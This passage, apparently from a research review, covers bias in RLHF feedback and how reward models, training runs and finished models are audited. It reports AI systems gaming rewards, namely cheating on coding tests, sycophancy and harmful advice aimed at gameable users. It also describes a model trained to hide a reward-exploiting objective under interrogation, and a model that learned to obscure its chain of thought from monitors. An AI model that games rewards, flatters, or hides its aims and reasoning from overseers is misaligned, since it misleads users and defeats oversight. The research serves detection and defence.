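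None of these experiments follows a known bias from one training round to the next, so they don't establish that self-judging compounds bias as the formula predicts. The most direct measurement is in *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), where models repeatedly revised their answers using their own feedback, but their weights never changed, so this wasn't training. Over ten rounds, they increasingly overrated their own work, reporting improvements that grew faster than the real ones. The effect was weaker in GPT-4 and Gemini than in the other models, but still present.

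Not every model begins by favouring its own text. Of the 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight preferred their own text, nine preferred other models' text and three showed almost no preference.

Retraining on labels from an independent source gives more encouraging results. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training. In each round, a fixed gold model labelled the latest policy's answers, and a new reward model was trained on those labels. The reward models became harder to exploit with each round, especially when they were trained on all the labels collected so far. Gains mostly levelled off after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. The policy was small, with 410 million parameters, and the gold model had no biases by definition. If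 biased people supplied the labels instead, each round would correct the reward model's mistakes but also train it on their bias again.

### Fewer answers to choose from

Preference training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) cites a measurement of how many plausible next steps a model has at each point in a text. The number is about 12 for models that have only been pretrained and about 1.2 for aligned ones. Some of this narrowing is desirable, because a helpful answer rules out many continuations. Supervised fine-tuning may account for part of it, although *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can increase or decrease diversity, depending on the model and the data.

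Raters' tastes may also contribute. The same paper cites evidence that annotators favour text that the starting model already considers likely, even among equally correct answers. If this preference adds a tenth of an answer's log-probability to its reward, training at a pressure of 10 squares the odds between two answers, so an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. Even a perfectly accurate reward model would preserve this bias.

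The loss of variety makes an amplified bias harder to reverse, because the reward model learns whether to favour agreement or correction only from pairs that contain one of each. If a model agrees 30% of the time, 42% of randomly drawn pairs of its answers are mixed in this way. At 96% agreement, fewer than 8% are, and at 99% only 2% are. Raters who wanted to discourage agreement would then seldom see a correction to choose instead. Wolf and colleagues found a similar difficulty with over-optimisation in general. Policies that continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early mistakes. Restarting each round from the original fine-tuned model was more reliable, but it limited how far training could go.

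## How can feedback and the models trained on it be audited?

Bias is easiest to correct in the labels, before training amplifies it. Auditors can look for problems in the labels, in the reward model or AI judge, during the training run and in the finished model. An audit of only one stage can miss problems that would be caught at another.

### What the labels reward

A preference dataset records choices without the reasons for them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to guess the reasons. The model reads each pair of answers along with the rater's choice and proposes principles that might explain the choice, such as choosing the more polite answer. A program groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For each pair, the model then judges which answer, if either, each principle favours. A principle that matches the rater's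 choice on 300 pairs and contradicts it on 100 scores 200, and the highest-scoring principles form a short constitution. To test the constitution, the researchers give it to a language model and count how many of the original choices the model reproduces.

One test reversed people's choices so that the worse answer usually won. GPT-4o wrote constitutions from 65 reversed pairs and used them to predict the choices on 65 others, doing well above chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. On the original choices, a constitution made GPT-4o's predictions slightly worse, presumably because the model could already predict what people tend to like. The method therefore seems better at revealing surprising preferences than at summarising ordinary ones. By default, it discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs, so it could miss a bias that affects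 only a small group of users.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the answers instead of a model's guesses. It turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's embedding from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each difference using about four of 32 possible features. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and describes it in words, and a second model checks the description against 300 other pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

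The researchers applied this to seven datasets. In votes from Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect they found in that dataset. They read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that voters had overwhelmingly chosen sexual or harmful content over appropriate refusals. *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which compares several preference datasets, also found that Arena votes do little to encourage less harmful answers.

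To test whether these labels mattered, Movva and colleagues reversed the 1,000 labels where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing scores 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, and its scores for other abilities hardly changed. The model was still wrong more than half the time, but the audit had helped the researchers find specific labels that lowered its safety score.

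Movva and colleagues ran Inverse Constitutional AI on the same votes, and it did not detect the preference for unsafe answers. Across five datasets, 28 of its 50 leading principles helped predict people's choices, compared with 43 of 50 features from the newer method. The newer method's developers made this comparison, and the older method did at least as well on a dataset about safety, so an auditor might reasonably use both.

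A description in words can still mislead. In Community Alignment, the dataset with annotators from five countries, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. The pairs suggest that this happened because the answers brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. One user wanted an outfit for a formal event and got advice about renting clothes to help the environment. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since most of these annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model might still learn to mark down sustainability even where it is relevant.

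The method is also poor at finding factual errors. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is right. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing, but only 30% on the crowdworkers' choices in HH-RLHF, so they leave much of what those crowdworkers rewarded undescribed.

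An auditor can run the first part of this analysis before anyone pays for labels, because it examines how the answers differ and doesn't depend on which one raters chose. If no pair contains one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them, the labels can't show whether raters prefer agreement or correction.

### Labels that change with the rater

Those methods treat a dataset as a whole, so they can't show whether distressing material changes an annotator's preferences over time, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect. Their framework is designed to detect such shifts directly. If the data include timestamps and a code for each annotator, an auditor could check whether preferences drift during a session, whether the drift follows a run of prompts about abuse or self-harm, and whether annotators under the same contractor shift together. Drift that remains after accounting for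 topic, model version and changes in the instructions would support their hypothesis.

They have not run the framework on real data, but their numerical examples suggest that the shift would be hard to detect. If distress affects a fifth of the labels and makes annotators 15 points more likely to prefer an answer that offers immediate emotional validation, overall preference for such answers rises by only three points, from 50% to 53%. With one label from each of 1,000 independent annotators, the margin of error would be about three points either way. If the annotators work in groups of 200 and their labels within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels carry as much information as 48 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 14 points. Checking whether colleagues agree wouldn't reveal the shift, because annotators who shift together continue to agree.

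Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also plan a pilot that needs no private data. It would give 200 prompts to three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3, and measure features such as how early each answer validates the user's feelings. The pilot would test these measurements but not whether tired annotators explain the results. GPT-4o rated the newly generated answers used in Tulu 3's preference training, so an AI judge could have caused any change at that stage.

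### Testing the reward model or judge

Auditors can give a reward model pairs of answers that differ in a single respect, such as the same claim made confidently and cautiously. Suppose the confident versions score 0.4 points higher on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to raters preferring the confident version about 60% of the time. If careful raters show no preference on the same pairs, the reward model has learned a preference they don't have. If they also prefer the confident version about 60% of the time, the bias comes from the raters.

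Changing only one thing about an answer is difficult, because rewriting it to agree with the user may also make its tone warmer. If the judge is an AI, the auditor also needs to swap the order of the answers and see whether the verdict changes.

A test set should also contain known bad answers, including very odd ones, such as the near-empty answers that fooled Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judge. Even if a judge rejects all 300 bad answers in a test set, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1%. The auditor should start with the flaws that have the highest exposure.

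These tests can only check for flaws that someone has already thought of. Beigi and colleagues developed Adversarial Reward Auditing, which trains one model to search for flaws and another to recognise them. The attacker is a language model that is rewarded for scoring highly with a frozen reward model and avoiding detection. The detector is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activity, just before it produces a score, to estimate the probability that an answer is genuinely good.

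Not every high-scoring answer from the attacker is an exploit, so the researchers need a way to choose examples of cheating for the detector to learn from. For each prompt, they take the answer that people chose and the one they rejected, and compare the attacker's answer with both:

$$S = (1 - C) \times G$$

Here $G$ is the attacker's score minus the chosen answer's score, divided by the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. $C$ measures whether, inside the reward model, the attacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the chosen answer does. Suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the chosen one 2 and the attacker's 4, so $G$ is 2. If $C$ is 0.9, the attacker's answer resembles an exaggerated version of what people liked, and $S$ is only 0.2. If $C$ is 0.2, it scored highly for some other reason, and $S$ is 1.6.

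After this contest, the researchers trained a new policy and multiplied its reward by the square or cube of the detector's estimate, so suspicious answers received very little reward. They also tried retraining the reward model on the attacker's answers without using the detector. The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were as follows.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Retrained reward model | With the detector |
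|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The detector eliminated most of the increase in sycophancy, and the model kept nearly all its gain in helpfulness (78.6, compared with 79.2 under ordinary training). The detector was less successful with coding, where the model still cheated almost five times as often as before training.

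Beigi and colleagues tested the detector on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model gave the two groups almost identical average scores, 0.91 and 0.89. The detector averaged 0.89 for the genuine answers and 0.21 for the exploits. GPT-4, which was given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34 respectively.

Exploits rarely make up half of real outputs, though. Suppose a detector makes 7% errors in each direction, roughly what the researchers report, and 1% of answers are exploits. Only about 12% of the answers it flags would then be exploits. The real error rates may also be higher. In another of their tests, the detector averaged 0.82 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Error rates as low as 7% would give a score above 0.85 on the same examples, so the reported rates must come from a different and probably easier set.

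The detector is weakest on kinds of cheating it wasn't trained on. One trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting padding, and vice versa, but detectors transferred to or from coding scored only 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss failures that come from the preference data itself. The method also needs access to the reward model's internal activity, which an outside auditor or a company renting an AI judge may not have.

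### Watching the training run

During training, a developer can compare the reward with a small set of trusted judgments and stop when the reward rises but the trusted judgments don't improve. The trusted judgments should come from people with enough time, the relevant documents and the means to run code. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that a bias shared by the original annotators would be in both sets, so those annotators shouldn't provide the trusted judgments. A stronger AI judge isn't necessarily safe either, since invented refusals fooled gpt-oss-120b.

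Beigi and colleagues plotted reward against true performance for three kinds of gaming and found that the two diverged at different times. With padding, true performance peaked early and then declined. With sycophancy, reward tracked true performance for a long time before the two diverged. With coding, reward jumped as soon as the model learned to cheat, and true performance fell below its starting level. That fall is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the ordinarily trained model passed more held-out tests than the starting model (37.1% against 31.6%). Still, the differences in timing suggest that developers should keep checking models throughout training, because true performance can decline after good early results.

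If experts compare the current version with the best earlier one on 400 prompts, the share of prompts on which they prefer the current version has a margin of error of about five points. They could detect a fall in that share from 50% to 45% but would often miss a fall to 48%. Detecting the smaller fall takes about 2,400 comparisons. At ten minutes each, that is 400 hours of expert time instead of 67.

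Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly signalling a decline, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A developer could pause at the first signal, collect another 400 judgments, and stop only if they confirm the decline.

Trusted judgments must also be kept from influencing training indirectly. A developer who trains 50 versions and releases the one with the best trusted score has optimised for that score, much as best-of-N selection does, so the final check needs fresh prompts. A random set of 400 prompts would contain only about eight from a group that makes up 2% of users, so serious harm to that group could leave the average score almost unchanged.

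### A model trained to hide its aim

Auditors of a finished model may not know what they are looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues turned this problem into a game in which four teams of people investigated a model with a hidden objective. The model was meant to exploit the biases of reward models without revealing that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. Their paper, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, reports that methods from the game went on to inform audits of production models.

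They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and chocolate in recipes. Then they used DPO to reward answers that exploited many of the biases, leaving out five. The model also began to exploit those five more often, which suggests that it had learned to pursue whatever reward models score highly, although the documents had described those five too.

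At this stage, the model often revealed the biases when Claude interrogated it. In one conversation, it attributed its film recommendations to flaws in its reward model. The researchers then trained it on similar conversations to prefer answers that concealed its aim. After that, it almost never revealed its aim, even when Claude already had this information or wrote the opening words of the model's reply.

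Two less direct approaches also failed, yielding almost nothing on the replica. In the first, the model continues the conversation by writing the user's next message. In the second, it completes a passage about why "the assistant" behaves strangely. Marks and colleagues had obtained information about the biases in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that worked on one model will work on a similar one.

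The researchers had more success looking inside the model. Using a sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama model's internal activity, they found a feature that was active both at the words where the new model applied a bias and when it read the documents about biases. But in the original model this feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, and the researchers knew which behaviours to look for. They didn't run a new game, so they say it is unclear whether the feature would have helped a team discover the secret.

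This model is an unusually hard case because ordinary preference training doesn't include documents about reward-model biases or teach concealment. Even so, the model hid only the reason for its behaviour. It still inserted decimals and recommended films, which someone could have noticed by comparing its answers with those of the original Llama model. Comparing behaviour before and after training is likely to be more reliable than asking a model about its motives.

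### How many conversations to read

That comparison works only if the auditor sees conversations in which the behaviour occurs. If a fraction $q$ of conversations are harmful, the probability of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ is $1 - (1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

For a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation, an auditor needs to read a random sample of 149 conversations if 2% are harmful, or 1,497 if 0.2% are. The lower rate may be more realistic for the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If 2% of users are gameable and the model encourages something harmful in a tenth of their conversations, 0.2% of all conversations are harmful.

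These figures also assume that the auditor recognises every harmful conversation. If the harm is subtle and she notices only half the cases, the first figure rises from 149 to 299. One case may also be too few to reveal a pattern. At a rate of 0.2%, she would need to read 10,000 conversations to expect 20 cases.

Sampling by user group can greatly reduce the number of conversations an auditor has to read. In the example, 10% of conversations with gameable users are harmful, so reading 29 conversations from that group gives a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful one. The auditor may not know which group is at risk, but she could divide users into 20 groups, for example by topic or by what the model remembers about them. Reading 29 conversations from each group takes 580, compared with the 1,497 needed with random sampling. This works only if the division puts the affected users together.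 In the simulations, the policy could identify gameable users by their favourite colour, and few auditors would think to group users that way.

Training pushes a policy towards high rewards, so conversations with unusually high rewards are also worth checking. If half of all harmful conversations fall in the top 1% by reward, then 10% of the conversations in that top 1% are harmful, and checking 29 of them is again enough. The concentration can be even greater. Beigi and colleagues analysed answers with very high rewards and found 74 verified exploits and 32 genuine answers for sycophancy, and 303 verified exploits and 2 genuine answers for coding.

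Auditors who check only the answers with the highest rewards overall could miss some gaming. When the booking tool failed, talking the user out of a trip earned more than admitting the error, but perhaps less than an ordinary successful booking. Auditors should therefore also look for answers that earned high rewards compared with other answers to the same kind of request. They still need a random sample of conversations to estimate how common the harm is across all users.

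### What an auditor can see

User conversations are private, so outside auditors usually can't see ratings alongside the conversations that prompted them. A company may be able to read both, subject to its privacy commitments, but a thumbs up comes without an explanation, and the company may be unable to ask the user for one. Auditors can use simulated or volunteer users instead, but both groups may leave out the people most at risk. Public benchmarks are a weak substitute because they missed most of the targeted harm in the simulated-user experiments.

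With paid annotators, an auditor can show the same pairs to other people or check performance on golden questions. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that available datasets often have timestamps but don't reliably identify annotators, and usually lack records of their workload, breaks and earlier tasks. The contractor may hold those records. Without them, an auditor can't easily tell a tired annotator from one who has always had unusual tastes.

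An AI judge is the easiest source of feedback to examine because an auditor can give it the same pair of responses a thousand times, reverse their order, or change one word and see whether the verdict changes. The auditor needs the exact model version and instructions used in training, but if a company rents its judge, the provider may have since replaced that version. The auditor also needs some trusted judgments to compare the verdicts with.

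## Which safeguards suit users, paid annotators and AI judges?

After an audit finds a problem, the developer still has to remove its cause. More time per answer helps an annotator who can't finish reading, but it won't stop a user from favouring flattery or an AI judge from accepting a punctuation mark as a maths answer.

### Asking users after the consequences

Users usually rate advice before they know how it turned out. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for optimising language models for people's well-being, argues that ratings from a single session favour answers that soothe the user straight away, often by agreeing. One remedy is to ask for the rating later.

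Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with simulated consequences. Their chatbot advised a shopper choosing among three products whose features only the chatbot could see. An AI model played the shopper and decided what to buy, if anything. It judged the chatbot's service only after learning the outcome, such as whether its new television had the 8K resolution it needed. The researchers trained one model on this hindsight feedback and, for comparison, another on judgments made before the shopper knew the outcome.

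An immediate rating reflects what a shopper expects to happen, and a chatbot can raise those expectations by lying. Suppose a false claim about 8K resolution earns five stars at first and one star once the shopper learns the truth, while admitting that no television meets the shopper's requirements earns three stars both times. Delaying the rating until the shopper learns the truth turns the lie's two-star advantage into a two-star disadvantage. Developers can also simulate the outcomes, as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation and so can't repeat the chatbot's claims.

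To measure how good the advice really was, Liang and colleagues scored each decision:

$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the shopper buys nothing} \\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks what the shopper needs} \\ \dfrac{\text{lowest price of a suitable product}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Someone who pays $500 for a suitable television when another suitable one costs $400 scores 0.8. In the simulations, training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but this score fell below zero. Training on later ratings raised both. The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with a chatbot trained one way or the other.

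| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they learned the outcome. A company comparing them in an A/B test using immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the better one.

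This is the best evidence for any of the safeguards aimed at users, but an AI model supplied all the training ratings, and the participants were shopping for needs the researchers assigned. Participants who bought nothing also learned nothing further, so a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a purchase would escape a bad later rating, much like the booking policy that talked users out of trips. The benefit outside shopping was smaller. On one sycophancy measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 68.5%, the one trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the one trained on hindsight 66.7%.

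A small study suggests that real users change their ratings too. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation. When it later detects a related event, such as an emailed booking confirmation, it asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave follow-up answers on 71 of 182 conversations. When they revised their trust in an answer, they mostly lowered it, often after checking other sources. The change was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and the researchers didn't train a model on the revised ratings.

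A developer can also watch what users do. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of small models that learn from their users, points out that people may be polite in words but not in actions. A shopper may thank the chatbot but leave without buying anything, and a cancelled booking can reveal a mistake that nobody noticed at the time. But these signals arrive late, and people cancel bookings for many reasons. Neither signal helps much when users keep enjoying flattery.

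### Ratings as flags instead of rewards

Developers can keep user ratings out of the reward and use them to decide which conversations a trained annotator should read. The policy then gets no direct reward for pleasing the user. But users flag only the problems they notice. A user who believes a false booking confirmation will give it a thumbs up, so annotators also need to read some conversations that users liked.

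*Learning through Discernment* recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions. Under that rule, a developer would trust a programmer's complaint that the code crashed, but not a patient's approval of a diagnosis.

Ranking answers by predicted ratings gives users more influence. Suppose the policy writes eight replies, three pass a quality check based on annotators' preferences, and the one of those three most likely to get a thumbs up is used for training. The check excludes flattering replies that fail it, but the most flattering of the three can still be chosen, and training will then make replies like it more common. This method therefore limits flattery only as well as the check detects it. Nie and colleagues, whose team at Meta selects some training examples in roughly this way, say it is still an open question how to use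 such signals well in reinforcement learning.

### Withholding what the policy knows about the user

A policy gains the most from gaming a small group of users when it can identify them, so removing profiles and memory while training on ratings should make such gaming much less rewarding. This safeguard is still a proposal, and the available evidence concerns how finished models respond to personal information, not what models learn when trained without it.

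Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users, written to invite undeserved agreement with the user's claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of someone else made little difference.

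Removing the profile isn't enough if the policy can still read old conversations. About 32,000 tokens of personal conversation, with no profile, raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation belonged to a different invented user. The same amount of maths, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models generally agree more when they have information about the user, although GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. In some models, synthetic conversations had about the same effect as real ones.

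The policy also gets clues from the message itself. With no profile or history, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages that signalled little openness to disagreement and 14% of those that signalled a lot. Williams and colleagues' policy learned to identify gameable users by talking to them. Withholding memory therefore makes it harder for a policy to target these users, but doesn't prevent it.

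Withholding information about users also makes a model less useful, since one that can't remember an allergy gives worse recipes. A developer could train on ratings without memory and restore it when the model is in use, but nobody knows whether the model would then handle personal information well. Training a separate model for each user would instead give the model more information about that user, and Williams and colleagues expect this to make targeting worse.

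### Helping annotators find errors

Annotators often approve a bad answer because they don't have time to find the flaw. Reading 300 lines of code may take an hour, but checking a claim that line 40 fails on an empty list takes a minute. An AI model that writes critiques can search for flaws and leave the annotator to check what it finds.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, from 2024, is the best-known early example of an AI model that helps annotators find errors. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Some of its critiques described problems that didn't exist, but people working with it made this mistake less often than it did alone. Annotators now sometimes have other aids too, as the annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 did.

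The main danger of giving annotators an AI critic is that they stop looking for errors themselves. Suppose an annotator finds half of all errors by herself, a critic finds 80%, and their misses are independent. Together they find 90%. If she only checks the critic's claims, they find at most 80%, and the remaining errors include every kind the critic misses. A policy can learn to make those errors, especially if the critic is related to the policy and has the same blind spots.

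Giving annotators the right documents and tool logs addresses a different problem, which is that they can't judge a response without seeing the relevant evidence. Chandna and colleagues found that the policy became much more accurate when they restored the missing story, but they did not test human annotators, who would also need time to read it. For long logs, a short, automatically generated list of failed tool calls might be more useful than the full record.

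Experts can recognise errors that other annotators don't know enough to spot, but they need time to do so. Wen and colleagues' experienced readers had only three minutes per answer, and the trained model's answers still misled them. Expert labels are therefore most useful on tasks where lack of knowledge is the main obstacle, and a developer who hires experts under the usual time limits may waste much of the money.

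Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues tested another way to direct reviewers' limited attention. They used a detector that reads a model's internal activity to send suspected lies to a more careful, simulated labeller. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that this worked better with larger models, but that the detector could wrongly flag many truthful answers when it had been trained on different data.

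Some fixes change which comparisons annotators see. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing preference data so that it includes enough claims that need correcting. Suppose 900 pairs contain a correct claim and raters choose the agreeing answer in 70% of them, while 100 contain a false claim and raters choose the agreeing answer in 40%. If a reward model can't distinguish the two kinds, it learns from data in which agreement wins 67% of the time. Giving both kinds equal weight lowers that to 55%. The researchers analysed existing labels but didn't train a model on balanced ones, so this is untested.

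Developers can also keep annotators anonymous. Meta's annotators either judge finished conversations or chat with the AI character themselves. Chatting may reveal their opinions to the policy, so finished conversations seem safer for politics and other subjects where the policy might agree with annotators to get a higher rating. Nobody has measured how much difference this choice makes either.

### Making an AI judge harder to exploit

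Asking an AI judge to compare two answers in both orders removes much of its position bias. Suppose it gives answer A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and 40% when A comes second. Averaging the log-odds gives about 62%. This cancels any bias that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, but it doubles the number of judgments. It also does little against gaming, because a policy can't control the order of the answers, and a judge biased toward confident answers will favor them in either position.

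Length bias matters more for reward hacking. Nie and colleagues filter their comparisons by differences in length and emoji count, to stop the reward model from relying on either. The same filter would work on an AI judge's labels. However, it can discard useful examples, because some longer answers are better for being more complete, and it may push a policy towards sounding confident instead.

The wording of a rubric can also create a bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, because judges applying them tended to favour sycophantic answers. They had Claude write a rubric for each value. In the rubric for social harmony, Claude told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with each rubric, and again with a rubric for the opposite value.

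After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set of rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite set. This gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10 to 3 points, and it was largest for supportiveness, at 6 points. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others, so rubrics about values don't always cause sycophancy. Before training, developers can check whether a rubric makes the judge prefer agreement with false claims. But training with a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.9%, so even rubrics that opposed these values reduced inappropriate agreement by only one point.

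A panel of judges helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept a worthless answer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority accepts it 10.4% of the time and all three accept it 0.8% of the time. Requiring a unanimous vote would reward the answer 25 times less often than a single judge would, so the policy should take much longer to learn it. But it would also reject more good answers, since three judges who each accept 95% of them would all accept only 86%.

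If the judges share the flaw, the panel still accepts the bad answer 20% of the time. The invented policies that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 show that judges can share a flaw, but both models come from OpenAI, so they aren't a good test of a panel from different companies. Mahmoud and colleagues used models from three companies, but to check another judge's verdicts rather than to supply the reward.

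Reference answers and programs that check results give the judge less room for error. Lyu and colleagues found no exploitation in any of the six runs with xVerify, the judge that was almost never fooled by worthless answers. The policy still exploited other judges that had the same references, so having a reference doesn't guarantee that a judge will resist exploitation. Liu, Xu and colleagues explain that automatic checks also need tasks with a known answer or a precise specification, and that many give feedback only on the final result. Scoring every step of the reasoning with a learned reward model gives more feedback, but such models can be noisy and lead to severe reward hacking.

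A developer who spots a trick during training can block it with a rule. Lyu and colleagues wrote simple detectors for 14 kinds of trick that caught all 6,123 examples in a test set and flagged none of 12,500 genuine solutions. But when they blocked one trick in each of four runs, the policy learned a different one every time. Exposure had predicted the new trick in three of the four runs. A developer repairing a judge therefore needs to look for the next likely flaw as well as fix the current one.

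Human spot checks can catch problems that every AI judge misses, which is how Liu, Yu and colleagues discovered the invented policies. The model being trained also can't query human readers millions of times, as it can an AI judge. But people can read only a small number of outputs, so rare tricks are easy to miss.

### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning can contain information that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to misbehave. A separate monitor can check the reasoning for such information. But if the judge that sets the reward also reads the reasoning, training may teach the model to write reasoning that the judge scores highly.

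According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 which say that automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. A 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, cited by Hollinsworth and colleagues, gives some support to the concern about evasion, as penalising plans to cheat taught a model to obscure its reasoning.

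The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI has disclosed that graders read the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It presented evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

Hiding the policy's reasoning from the judge preserves a second source of evidence about what the policy is doing, but it doesn't improve the judge's verdicts. That evidence can also be misleading, as in the simulated-user experiments, where the therapy policy justified its harmful advice as good for the user although no one had trained it on its written reasoning.

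### Divergence limits and ensembles

Limiting how far a policy can move from its starting model is a particularly weak defence against targeting, because the limit usually applies to the average over all conversations. Suppose the starting model encourages a harmful habit 1% of the time, and training raises this to 100% for the 2% of users who are gameable and changes nothing else. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is then

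$$0.02 \times \ln\frac{1}{0.01} \approx 0.09$$

Choosing the best of four answers produces a divergence of $\ln 4 - \frac{3}{4}$, or about 0.64, by the standard formula. A divergence limit loose enough to allow that mild selection would also allow the targeting.

The limit also keeps the policy close to the starting model's faults. In most of Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments, the starting model's own rate of undetected deception affected the final rate about as much as the reward model's preference for deception did. A developer should therefore check the starting model before deciding how strict to make the limit.

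To guard against mistakes in a reward model, a developer can train an ensemble of several and reward each answer cautiously, for example by its lowest score. Suppose three reward models score a padded answer 4, 1 and 1, and a plain one 2, 2 and 2. Both answers average 2, but the plain one gets the higher reward if the lowest score is used. If all three models have learned to reward padding and score the padded answer 4, the ensemble doesn't help.

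Reward models that learn from the same labels are likely to share errors. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because their members made similar mistakes. Ensembles also can't correct a bias that the raters have. Meta's CharacterFlywheel team evaluates new versions with two kinds of preference model; one scores answers individually and the other compares them. Both started from the same Llama model and learned from the same preference data, so they may well agree when they are wrong.

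### Does mixing sources help?

Mixing sources can help if they have different biases, but the result depends on how much weight each one has. Suppose users prefer a flattering answer to an honest one 60% of the time and annotators prefer it 20% of the time. If users supply a share $s$ of the labels, the flattering answer wins a proportion

$$0.6s + 0.2(1-s)$$

of comparisons. This passes 50% when users supply more than three-quarters of the labels. The table shows what happens to a model that starts out flattering 30% of the time and trains at a pressure of 10, under the same simplified assumptions as the earlier examples of amplification.

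| Users' share of labels | Flattering answer wins | Flattery after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | under 1% |
| 70% | 48% | 16% |
| 80% | 52% | 49% |
| 100% | 60% | 96% |

Raising the share of user labels from 70% to 80% triples the rate of flattery, although it hardly changes the labels overall. A mix that worked well can therefore fail after a modest change in its weights, which is roughly what OpenAI thinks happened with GPT-4o.

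The weights also have to be right in each kind of situation. Williams and colleagues' safety examples helped little even when they outnumbered the user ratings, probably because they covered different requests. For annotators to counterbalance users, they need to label the same kinds of conversation that users rate, including those with vulnerable users.

Mixing labels doesn't help when both sources make the same mistake. For instance, annotators and AI judges may both like a confident tone, and combining their labels would keep that preference. Verified outcomes are more useful because they don't depend on anyone's impression, and *Learning through Discernment* recommends adding them where they exist. Han and colleagues suggest counting user approval only after an answer has passed a quality threshold. Approval then couldn't make up for a failing answer, however heavily approval was weighted,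 but this suggestion is also untested.

### Safeguards compared

| Cause | Safeguard | Source it suits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
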